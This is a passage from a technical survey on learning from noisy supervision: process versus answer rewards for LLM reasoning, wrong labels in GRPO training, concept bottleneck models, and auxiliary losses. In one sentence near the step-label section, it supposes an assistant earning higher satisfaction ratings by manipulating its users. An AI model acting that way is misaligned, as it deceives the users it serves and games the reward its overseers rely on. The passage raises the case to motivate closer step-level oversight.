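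The proof compares answer labels with *true* step rewards, so it doesn't directly cover wrong step labels. If the answer labels are exact and the step labels are systematically wrong, the theorem is a reason to use the answer labels, because more data shrinks the error from learning with them but doesn't remove the error in the step labels. The result also covers only a fixed collection of solutions. Jia and colleagues leave open the case in which the policy keeps generating new solutions as it trains.

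Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of success after a step. Jia and colleagues prove that when these labels are used as step rewards, a policy that maximises their sum can be much worse than the best one, even if every estimate is exact. The safe reward is the *advantage*, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it.

A two-step problem shows why. If the first step is X, every continuation succeeds 60% of the time. If it is Y, one continuation always succeeds and the other always fails, but the model that samples the continuations finds the good one only 10% of the time. The chances of success after each step are 0.6 and 0.6 along X, which sum to 1.2, and 0.1 and 1.0 along the best route through Y, which sum to 1.1. The sum ranks X higher, although the best route through Y always succeeds. If the sampling model chooses X and Y equally often, its chance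 of success at the start is 0.35. The advantages then sum to 0.25 for X and 0.65 for Y, which correctly ranks Y higher.

### Step scores from answer labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to read step scores directly from a scorer that has seen only answer labels. They start with two copies of a language model. One, the reference, stays fixed. The other trains until the following quantity is high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest:

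r(solution) = β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference)

β is a constant, which they set to 0.05. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. Adding up the terms for the tokens in one step gives that step's score.

Suppose the trained copy gives the line "12 × 8 = 96" a probability of 0.50 and the reference gives it 0.25. The step scores 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. If "12 × 8 = 86" has a probability of 0.01 under the trained copy and 0.04 under the reference, it scores about −0.069, even though the training data had no label for either line.

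Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores is a kind of average, over the reference model's possible continuations, of the reward r for the finished solution. This average lies between the ordinary mean, which a soft Monte Carlo label estimates, and the maximum, which a hard one estimates. A small β moves it towards the maximum and a large β towards the mean. This identity holds for any two language models, even if the second copy has learned nothing and every score is zero. It shows what the scores represent, but their quality depends on how well r predicts right answers.

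The team trained its scorers on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. These scorers did better at best-of-N on MATH than the team's own version of Math-Shepherd, a widely used method that trains a step scorer on Monte Carlo labels. Collecting data for Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as training a scorer on answer labels.

Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement. Those are Monte Carlo labels, which largely repeat information already in the answer labels, so the result doesn't show that step labels in general are superfluous. A person who marks a step wrong because there aren't two days in a day adds new information, but the experiment included no such labels. It also measured success by final answers, so it can't show whether the reasoning in the selected solutions was sound.

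### Answer labels are wrong too

Any method that derives step scores from answer labels inherits any errors in those labels. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much these errors matter. Both used reinforcement learning in which a solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier reports that models learn well even when every label is wrong. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, that had been marked wrong. Many were actually right, because some problems had several valid answers and the automatic checker sometimes failed to recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar format. Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4% of the data affected by these problems and trained the same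 model on the remaining 12,769 problems. With every label wrong, it scored 8.5% to 10% lower than with clean labels. The average drop grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong to 9.8% when all were, and they concluded that no level of noise is safe.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that models were much more tolerant of wrong answer labels. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. They corrupted a label by replacing it with the model's most frequent wrong answer across 96 sampled solutions. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, deteriorated when 50% or more of the labels were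 wrong.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that offers one way to test whether these findings conflict. A wrong label is *active* if the model sometimes produces that answer and *inactive* if it never does. The difference matters because GRPO, the usual training algorithm, samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average.

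The right answer to the earlier pen problem is 76. Suppose five of eight sampled solutions answer 76, two answer 66 and one answers 72. If the label is wrongly 66, the two solutions that match it get a training weight of about +1.73, and the other six, including all five right ones, get about −0.58. If the label is 9,999, every solution gets a reward of 0, which equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

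Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with each type of noise. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards it scored as follows.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active noise did more harm than inactive noise at every level, and at 90% it left the model worse than before training. But the idea that inactive labels merely waste data doesn't fully explain the results. The model scored 40.5% when trained on 4,000 problems with half the labels inactive, which left 2,000 good labels, but 44.5% when trained on 800 problems with a tenth inactive, which left only 720. Some of this gap may arise because problems with inactive labels take up room in each training batch, and some may be variation between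 runs.

The distinction doesn't explain the disagreement over safe levels, because both studies used the model's own wrong answers, which are active noise. Rahman and colleagues found less harm even though they chose the most frequent wrong answer, which should be the most active kind.

Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, such as a whole number from 1 to 1,000, which a model would seldom produce. These should behave like inactive noise, but they pushed the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting point. The difference between active and inactive noise is probably a matter of degree. If a model gives the wrong answer used as the label 1% of the time, at least one solution will match it in about 15% of groups of 16. A single match in such a group gets a training weight of about +3.9, so rare matches can produce large updates when no good labels counteract them.

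Much of the apparent conflict comes from using different baselines. Zhu and Kang measure losses against clean training, while the claim that Qwen models kept their gains at 70% noise is based on a comparison with the same models before training. On the before-training baseline, the studies partly agree, since the model that Zhu and Kang trained entirely on wrong labels also beat its starting point when it had one attempt per problem. At low noise, a 1.5% loss could count as "close" to clean training, and it is hard to detect on any one test. With 500 questions and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a score is about 1.8 points. The steady decline across noise levels is better evidence of a real effect than the result at 10% noise alone.

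The remaining differences are in the set-ups. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it could learn from every clean label. They also used a learning rate one-fifth of the other study's. They identified wrong answers with an automatic checker, and a similar procedure had marked some right answers as wrong in the earlier data. If 16.4% of their corrupted labels were also right, a nominal 30% of wrong labels would really be about 25%. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

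Natural errors may matter more in practice than constructed ones. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 62% were wrong. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than models trained on the corrected ones. The 62% error rate is far above 30%, so the result is compatible with both studies.

Rahman and colleagues also found that they could predict which models would cope with wrong answer labels by whether the written reasoning supported the answer before reinforcement learning began. Llama models often gave right answers that their reasoning did not justify, and they fitted wrong labels almost as easily as right ones. Extra pretraining on mathematics, followed by training on worked solutions that included the reasoning, let a Llama model improve even when 70% of labels were wrong. Supervising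 the reasoning can therefore make a model less vulnerable to bad answer labels, although these worked solutions were chosen by their final answers and had no step labels.

### When imperfect step labels still help

A step label adds information only if it helps separate good reasoning from bad among solutions with the *same* answer label. Suppose 20% of right-answer solutions contain a wrong step, roughly the rate Uesato and colleagues found for their answer-based model. A labeller flags 60% of these faulty solutions and 10% of the sound ones. Discarding the flagged solutions cuts the share of faulty ones from 20% to 10%. If the labeller flagged faulty and sound solutions equally often, the share would stay at 20%.

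The benefit shrinks when faults are rare. If only 3.5% of right-answer solutions are faulty, the same labeller reduces that share to 1.6%, but 82% of the solutions it flags are sound. When problems are easy and a good scorer is already in place, the drawbacks of imperfect step labels may outweigh their benefits.

When a solution's answer is wrong, a step label is useful for locating the mistake, and even a fairly inaccurate labeller can help with that. If physics annotators are 66% accurate, as estimated earlier, and their misses are spread evenly over the other nine steps of a ten-step solution, each label would still carry about 1.3 of the possible 3.3 bits. Systematic misses, such as always blaming the longest step, could instead train a scorer to penalize long steps.

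The source of a step label matters as much as its accuracy, because a label based on the reference answer can repeat that answer's errors. Suppose the reference answer to the pen problem is wrongly given as 66. Monte Carlo sampling will then tend to mark the correct line "12 × 8 = 96" as wrong, because its continuations reach 76, and to accept "12 × 8 = 86", which leads to 66. Yeadon and colleagues found that a false reference can mislead a language-model judge in the same way. A labeller that checks the multiplication without seeing the reference can expose the error by contradicting the answer label. Judges are less accurate overall without the reference, so hiding it is most useful where the answer labels are in doubt.

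Step labels probably add the least in mathematics, because a bad step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues expect step labels and answer labels to diverge more in other settings. For instance, an assistant may earn higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. More of these ratings would only reinforce the manipulation, whereas someone judging the assistant's individual actions, even unreliably, has some chance of catching it.

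## Training a concept layer on wrong labels

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from its predicted concepts, so errors in the concept labels can cause errors in the answer. How much harm the label errors do depends on how engineers train the part that predicts the concepts and the part that computes the answer.

### Three training schemes, and correction by a person

The *concept predictor*, g, turns an image x into a value for each concept. The *answer predictor*, f, turns those values into an answer. Given concept labels c and the right answer y, Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

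- *Independent* training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the labels c.
- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, then fits f to predict y from g's outputs.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once, using the answer loss plus λ times the concept losses.

The answer doesn't affect what g learns in independent or sequential training. In joint training, the answer loss also adjusts g, so a concept output can move away from its label if that makes the answer more accurate.

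After training, a person can look at an image, overwrite a concept that g got wrong and let f recompute the answer. Researchers call this an *intervention*. For example, if g misses the grey back of a Le Conte's Sparrow, the person sets "grey back" to 1, and the predicted species may change. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that interventions also test how the model uses its concepts. If accuracy doesn't rise as a person supplies more true concepts, the model isn't using the concepts as people understand them.

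### Random flips on birds and animals

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how random label errors affect these models. They used the image collections CUB, which has 200 bird species and 112 concepts, and AwA2, which has 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label independently with a fixed probability. In their main experiments, they trained the concept predictor and the class predictor independently of each other. The table gives their results on CUB.

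| Flip probability | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The animal models were less affected by the noise. Their accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.3% at 20% noise and 41.9% at 40%, while concept accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.3%. Park and colleagues also tried replacing right answers with wrong ones at the same rates. Corrupting the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both.

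The sudden drop on CUB may be partly because it has only about 30 training images per species. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, fewer than 0.1% of a species' concepts will be mislabeled on most of its images. At 30% the share is about 0.6%, and at 40% it is nearly 10%, or about 11 of the 112 concepts. AwA2 has hundreds of images per animal, so this should be rare there even at 40%.

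### Why small concept errors cost so much

With 112 concepts per photograph, a concept accuracy of 96.5% means about four wrong concepts, and 85.4% means about 16. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so a network could score fairly well by always answering "absent". The concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour. If a bird has about one property from each group, that network would be right about 75% of the time, only about 10 points below the lower figure.

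The errors were also concentrated in a minority of the concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average drop across all concepts. About 23% of the concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. Some gap is inevitable because the researchers chose the set by the size of the drop, but a gap this large means that about 26 concepts produced nearly all of the 16 errors.

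The susceptible concepts also mattered most for the answer. The answer predictor was linear, so it gave each concept a weight for each species. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible. If susceptibility and weight were unrelated, that would happen for fewer than one species in a thousand.

Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise hides rare concepts in particular. At 40% noise, a concept present in 5% of images is labeled "present" in 41% of all images, while one present in half the images is still labeled "present" in 50%. A network trained on such labels may also default to predicting "absent", which is right for most concepts but wrong for those a given bird has, and these often identify the bird. This would explain why accuracy on susceptible concepts fell below one half.

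A linear answer predictor makes such errors worse because it takes a weighted sum of the concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compared a linear predictor with one that matches the whole list of concepts to a typical list for each class. When the researchers corrupted the predicted concepts of test images, the matching method was more robust, probably because no single concept could dominate the result. More flexible answer predictors don't necessarily help. Park and colleagues replaced the linear predictor with a two-layer network, which did slightly worse at every noise level they tested.

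### What correction can't repair

Correcting every concept removes all errors from the concept predictor g, so the remaining errors come from the answer predictor f. At 20% noise, full correction raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 95.7%, which means that most of the loss came from wrong concept predictions. At 40% noise, full correction raised accuracy to only 53.1%, less than the clean model achieved without corrections. The answer predictor had also learned from flipped labels. For Le Conte's Sparrow, its weights kept roughly their original order at 20% noise, but at 40%, "grey back" had very little weight and some irrelevant concepts had gained large weights.

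Sequential training uses the same concept predictor g as independent training, but trains f on g's outputs instead of the noisy labels. At 30% noise, it identified 47.0% of bird species, compared with 23.3% for independent training. On the animals at 40% noise, it reached 70.1%, compared with 41.9%. A large part of the loss under independent training therefore came from fitting f to randomly flipped labels and then giving it predictions with a different pattern of errors. But at 40% noise on the birds, the accuracy of sequential training also collapsed, to 6.1%.

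Noisy labels also made the models more sensitive to mistaken corrections. When the researchers set a few concepts to the wrong value, models trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy than a model trained on clean labels, which lost little.

### Two remedies from the same study

Park and colleagues' first remedy changes the training. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* looks for network weights w whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly:

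minimise over w the largest value of loss(w + e), for all changes e of length at most ρ

Each training step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. The method is based on the idea that a network that has memorised individual wrong labels tends to reach a narrow minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply.

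The gains were modest. On the CUB bird dataset, species accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels, from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40% noise. The gain was largest with clean labels, so on CUB the method seems to improve training in general more than it addresses label noise specifically. On AwA2 the method helped more under noise, with a gain of 4.7 points at 40% noise compared with 1.3 points with clean labels.

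The other remedy chooses which concepts a person should correct. It ranks them by entropy,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, so the person starts with the concepts that the model is least sure about. At 20% noise, ten randomly chosen corrections raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it to 82.0%. Adding sharpness-aware training brought it to 85.1%.

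At 40% noise, accuracy reached only 12.4% with both remedies and ten corrections. A better choice of which concepts to correct can't overcome the damage to the answer predictor, which limits accuracy even when a person corrects all 112 concepts. Ranking concepts by entropy also assumes that the model is unsure where it is wrong. That is reasonable for random label flips, which pull predictions towards one half, but a model trained on consistently wrong labels can be confident in its mistakes. The ranking would then put those concepts last for correction.

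### Learning from a preference for the label

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept loss instead. Its method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), adapts a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. CPO assumes only that the label is better than the model's own guess, not that the label is right.

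For each concept, the method samples a value c′ from the model's current prediction and compares it with the label c:

loss = −log σ(log p(c) − log p(c′))

Here p(c) and p(c′) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two values, and σ is the function that converts any number into a probability. If the sample equals the label, the difference is zero, the loss is the constant log 2, and the model doesn't change. If they differ, the loss reduces to −log p(c), which is ordinary cross-entropy. The sample differs from the label with probability 1 − p(c), so the average update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by that number:

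cross-entropy: 1 − p(c)  CPO: (1 − p(c))²

When the model gives a label a probability of 0.9, cross-entropy pushes it towards that label with strength 0.1 and CPO with strength 0.01. At 0.5 the strengths are 0.5 and 0.25, and at 0.1 they are 0.9 and 0.81. CPO therefore has little effect once the model gives a label a high probability, so a model trained with CPO should be slower to memorise wrong labels completely.

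Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the CPO gradient no more than they distort the cross-entropy gradient. This is because CPO's updates are smaller. Its updates from correct labels are smaller too, so the theorem doesn't show that correct labels gain influence relative to wrong ones. If the model already gives the true value a probability of 0.9, a wrong label produces an update nine times as large as a correct one does under cross-entropy, but 81 times as large under CPO.

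The formulas also give the probability q that each method eventually assigns to the true value. If 20% of the labels on similar images are flipped, cross-entropy settles at q = 0.8. CPO settles where 0.8(1 − q)² = 0.2q², which gives q = 2/3, so it is less confident but still favours the true value. If 90% of the labels on some recognisable kind of image are wrong, q settles at 0.1 under cross-entropy and 0.25 under CPO, so both models learn the error.

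The experiments support CPO more strongly than the theorem does. In one experiment, the researchers changed labels within related groups of CUB concepts, for instance from red wings to brown. They trained the models jointly, so the results aren't directly comparable with Park and colleagues' main figures. Concept quality in this experiment is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

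| Concept groups altered | Species accuracy, cross-entropy | Species accuracy, CPO | Concept quality, cross-entropy | Concept quality, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

CPO's lead in species accuracy grew from 4.7 points with unaltered labels to 9.8 points at 40% noise, so it seems to counter label noise on CUB. It protected concept quality much less than species accuracy. From the first row to the last, species accuracy under CPO fell by only two points, while concept quality fell more than halfway to chance level.

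In another test, the researchers flipped more labels where annotators had been less sure, from 10% of the most certain labels to 40% of the least certain. CPO raised species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%. Its probabilities also showed doubt in a way that would be more useful to a person choosing what to correct. When the researchers covered the bird in one photograph, the CPO model gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.53, while the model trained with cross-entropy gave 0.01.

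### When the person makes mistakes

Most tests of concept correction assume that the person making the corrections is always right. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that can allow for mistakes, because it learns which concepts tend to occur together. It assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of several groups, such as all-black birds, that the training data doesn't name. When a person corrects one concept, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the group probabilities, which in turn change its predictions for the other concepts.

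To allow for mistakes, the model applies the earlier flip formula to the person's answers, with ε as the probability of a wrong answer. Suppose a bird is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, and 95% of the first group and 5% of the second have black wings. The bird is from the first group and has black wings, but the person mistakenly answers "no" when asked about them. If the model treats the answer as certain, the probability of the correct group falls from 50% to 5%. With ε = 0.2, it falls only to 23%, and later correct answers can restore it more easily.

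The study tested this on CUB by flipping 20% of a simulated person's answers. It measured average species accuracy as the person worked through the concepts, starting with the most uncertain. Allowing for mistakes raised this average from 82.3% to 93.7%. An ordinary model with binary concepts had no groups to check an answer against. When the researchers gave it softened values of 0.8 instead of 1 and 0.2 instead of 0, its average fell from 83.0% to 75.5%.

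The simulation was favourable to the method because the model used the exact error rate and the mistakes were independent. A person who confuses two similar species might give several wrong answers that are consistent with each other, so comparing them wouldn't expose the error.

### Labels that describe the species, not the photograph

Even the "clean" labels in these bird experiments are wrong about many individual photographs. The original CUB annotators labelled each image separately. Koh and colleagues then took a majority vote within each species and gave all its images the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these species-level labels agree with the per-image annotations about 82% of the time. When they counted only the annotations marked as certain, agreement rose only to about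 84%.

Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, since only one person labelled each image. But a species-level label can also mark a bird's legs as grey when the image doesn't show them, and the vote removes differences between males and females. These last two kinds of error are systematic, because a model can predict them from the species.

A concept accuracy of 96.5% therefore measures how often a model matches the species-level labels, not how often it correctly sees the concepts in a photograph. A model that reported only what each photograph showed would match those labels about 82% of the time. To do much better, it must take the shortcut of recognising the species and filling in that species' usual properties, including ones it can't see, and training on these labels rewards it for doing so.

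The same caution applies to the 99.8% accuracy after full correction. The corrections in such tests come from the species-level labels, which nearly identify the species by themselves. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, the best identified only 37.5% of test images correctly. That figure isn't a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and leave out finer visual details, but it suggests that a person correcting only what is visible would help less than the simulations imply.

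A smaller experiment by Park and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had ChatGPT label the concepts for each bird species. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, a figure so low that it probably counts only concepts marked as present. A model trained on these labels still identified 68.5% of birds, compared with 50.4% for a model trained with 20% of the labels flipped at random, probably because ChatGPT gave each species one fixed set of labels. Consistent labels can help a model tell species apart even when they describe the birds badly, so good answers are weak evidence of correct concept labels.

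### Concept outputs that leak

Researchers call the extra information in a concept output *leakage*. Espinosa Zarlenga defines *task leakage*, the part that concerns the answer, as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's output for it and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits, and a yes-or-no concept supplies at most one, but a graded output can supply more. In *inter-concept leakage*, the output for one concept carries extra information about another concept.

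Espinosa Zarlenga traces the idea to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image affected each concept output, and found that a concept predictor could be accurate while relying on features unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded outputs let the answer predictor use information about other concepts or about the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its output for "young".

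*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy that true concepts allow. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead estimates the extra information in each concept output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed scores of this second kind for four designs, training each once. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but it did so because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts.

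*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a test in which researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so each image's labels were unrelated to its content. A model that used only the labelled meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, two models with binary concepts scored 1%, which is chance. A model with 892 graded concept outputs scored 65.3%, about the same as with the original labels.

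Correcting that model's concepts also made it less accurate. With unshuffled labels on the ten-category version of the dataset, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% as the researchers revealed 50 true concepts, while the binary models improved. The corrections overwrote information the answer predictor was using.

Binary outputs don't prevent every kind of leakage. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a list of yes-or-no values can identify a species when all images of that species share the same labels. They also limited each concept output to a small patch of the image. A separate classifier could then identify the species from the concept outputs with 43% accuracy, down from 72%, which suggests that much of the information had come from elsewhere in the photograph. Even then, the models often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its wings, body and tail.

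Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. If the concept list for an animal classifier omits "scales", a model confined to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Letting extra information through can make the answer more accurate, and corrections to the concepts can still work if training also minimises the answer loss with all concepts set to their true values. This is a good defence of leakage when the aim is accurate answers that respond to correction, but a weaker one when someone wants to read the concepts as a full account of how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that an incomplete list can't provide that account anyway.

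### Whether noisy labels increase leakage, and whether it is gaming

Noisy concept labels can increase leakage under joint training. Random flips weaken the link between each image and its concept labels, while the answer labels stay reliable. The answer loss can then shape the concept outputs more strongly than the concept labels do.

Park and colleagues' results fit this account. At 40% noise, their jointly trained bird model identified species with 50.1% accuracy, compared with 4.0% under independent training, yet its concept accuracy was only 57.3%. The animal model's accuracy was 81.7% on answers and 57.4% on concepts. Penaloza and colleagues' table shows the same pattern with a different kind of noise and a different measure of concept quality.

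If the bird model had passed on only yes-or-no values with independent errors, it couldn't have identified so many birds correctly with a concept accuracy of 57.3%. For two species that differ on 40 concepts, the predicted values would match the correct one better only about four times in five, and the model has to rule out 199 wrong species. The concept outputs must have carried more information than their accuracy suggests.

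Some of that information may be legitimate. Under heavy noise, an output of 0.55 instead of 0.45 can be real evidence that a concept is present, but the accuracy figure ignores such differences. Neither study measured leakage as noise increased, so label noise is the likely but unproven cause. The shuffled-label test shows that graded outputs can carry the answer even when the labels are unrelated to the images. It doesn't show that shuffling increased the leakage, because the model was about as accurate before the shuffle and its outputs may have passed on features from the network beneath them.

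Leakage makes the answer more accurate but can leave the concept score unchanged or lower, as it did in the jointly trained models, so leakage by itself isn't gaming.

The species shortcut on CUB comes closer, because it raises the concept score without the model observing the bird any better. But the model is learning to predict the labeller's mistakes, since it reproduces labels that were already wrong.

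The practical danger is still similar, because a model can score well on answers while its intermediate steps are poor. Training the two parts separately stops the answer loss from pushing extra information into the concepts, but on the birds at 40% noise it left species accuracy at 4.0% or 6.1%. Someone who compared only answer accuracy would choose joint training, even though the jointly trained model gets 43% of its concepts wrong.

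## Training on auxiliary losses and written steps that are wrong

Unlike a concept bottleneck, a model trained with an auxiliary loss can produce its answer without using the supervised step. Wrong labels on hidden steps can therefore damage the steps without harming the answer, or damage both. Wrong steps in written solutions that a model learns to imitate can have the same effects.

### What a wrong label adds to the gradient

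The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For the layers that the answer and the readout share, it is a sum:

total gradient = task gradient + λ × step gradient

In the pen problem, the readout produces a number ĉ that should be 96. Suppose the labeller writes 96 + e, where e is the labelling error, and the step loss is ½(ĉ − 96 − e)². Then

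step gradient = (ĉ − 96) × ∇ĉ − e × ∇ĉ

where ∇ĉ is the gradient of the readout's output. A correct label would produce only the first term, so the error adds −λe∇ĉ to the total.

If the label error e is random and averages zero, the term it adds to the updates cancels out over many examples. Until then, it adds variance to the updates proportional to λ² times the variance of e. Averaging over a batch of 64 examples divides that added variance by 64. If the labeller always writes 86 instead of 96, e is −10 every time and the added term never cancels. It keeps pulling the model towards 86 with a strength proportional to λ, whatever the batch size. Halving λ halves this pull and cuts the variance from random errors to a quarter.

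Randomly flipping yes-or-no labels at a rate below one half only makes the readout's predictions less confident, as the earlier flip formula implies, though random flips of such labels don't average out to zero.

How far a systematic pull moves the weights depends on how strongly the answer loss resists it. As a simple model, let w be one quantity in the shared layers. The answer is best at w = 0, with loss ½aw², and the wrong labels fit best at w = b, with loss ½(w − b)². The total loss is lowest at

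w = λb / (a + λ)

When a = 1, w settles at b/2 if λ = 1 and at b/11 if λ = 0.1. When a = 0.01, the answer barely depends on w, and even λ = 0.1 leaves w at 0.91b. When a = 0, the labels alone determine w, however small λ is, and w stays at b if engineers later set λ to zero. Lowering λ therefore protects the answer better than the supervised step, so the readout can keep producing 86 while the answer remains 76.

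Wrong labels can help early in training and hurt later, which is also a reason to lower λ gradually instead of starting low. If the readout is 20 and the correct value is 96, a label of 86 moves the readout closer to 96. Once the readout reaches 86, the same label keeps it from reaching 96. Lowering λ gradually uses the labels while their errors are small compared with the model's own, then trains mainly on the answer loss. The loss threshold in Lee and colleagues' deeply supervised networks was an early, simple version of this.

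### How much weight noisy labels deserve

The idea that training on a related task can improve a network's hidden layers goes back to Caruana (1997). In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) worked out how much weight such a task should get when its labels contain random error. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one each for the main and auxiliary tasks, trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. The noise in the auxiliary labels is δ times that in the main labels.

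For a linear network and a small learning rate, they derived

error with auxiliary task / error without it = 1 − ρ² × λ(1 − λδ²) / (1 + λ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the weights that the two outputs give to the hidden units. It is 0 for unrelated tasks and 1 for identical ones. The error is lowest at

λ = √(1 + 1/δ²) − 1

The table applies these formulas to the most favourable case, ρ = 1.

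| Auxiliary noise relative to main noise (δ) | Best λ | Error reduction at best λ | λ above which the task does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 38% | 4 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 17% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.11 |

In this theory, some positive weight on the auxiliary task always helps, but noisier labels reduce the possible benefit and make more weights harmful. At δ = 2, a λ of 1 would make the error 2.5 times as large as with no auxiliary task.

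The theory covers only random error. It assumes that the same hidden weights are ideal for both tasks, which rules out a systematic pull away from those weights. The remaining error is proportional to the learning rate, so engineers can shrink it by lowering the rate. That wouldn't remove a systematic pull, because the learning rate doesn't change where the total loss is lowest.

A side result from Milanesio and colleagues supports giving auxiliary labels more weight early in training. They simulated training from 900 combinations of starting weights and tasks. With an auxiliary task at λ ≈ 0.41, 825 runs reached the error that the theory predicts, compared with 457 without one. Most of the other runs got stuck in poor solutions. The auxiliary labels thus helped the network find a good region, and they matter less once it is there. The simulations kept λ fixed, so they don't directly test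 lowering it during training.

### Corrupting auxiliary labels on purpose

Few experiments corrupt auxiliary labels at known rates. *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?* (Khanal and Kanan, 2021) did so with whole tasks instead of reasoning steps. Khanal and Kanan split the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 photographs into two 50-category tasks and trained one network on both, with equal weights. Accuracy on the first task was 75.6% when the network trained on that task alone and 79.5% when it trained on both.

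They then replaced the second task's labels with random wrong ones at 12 rates from 0 to 100%. The first task gradually lost its gain, and at full corruption its accuracy was about the same as when it was trained alone, even though the second task's accuracy had dropped from 80.9% to almost zero.

This result is reassuring about random error, but the experiment's design limited the possible harm. The researchers doubled the network's width, which left room for both tasks, and kept the version that did best on the first task's clean validation images. In practice, engineers may not have clean validation labels for the task they care about.

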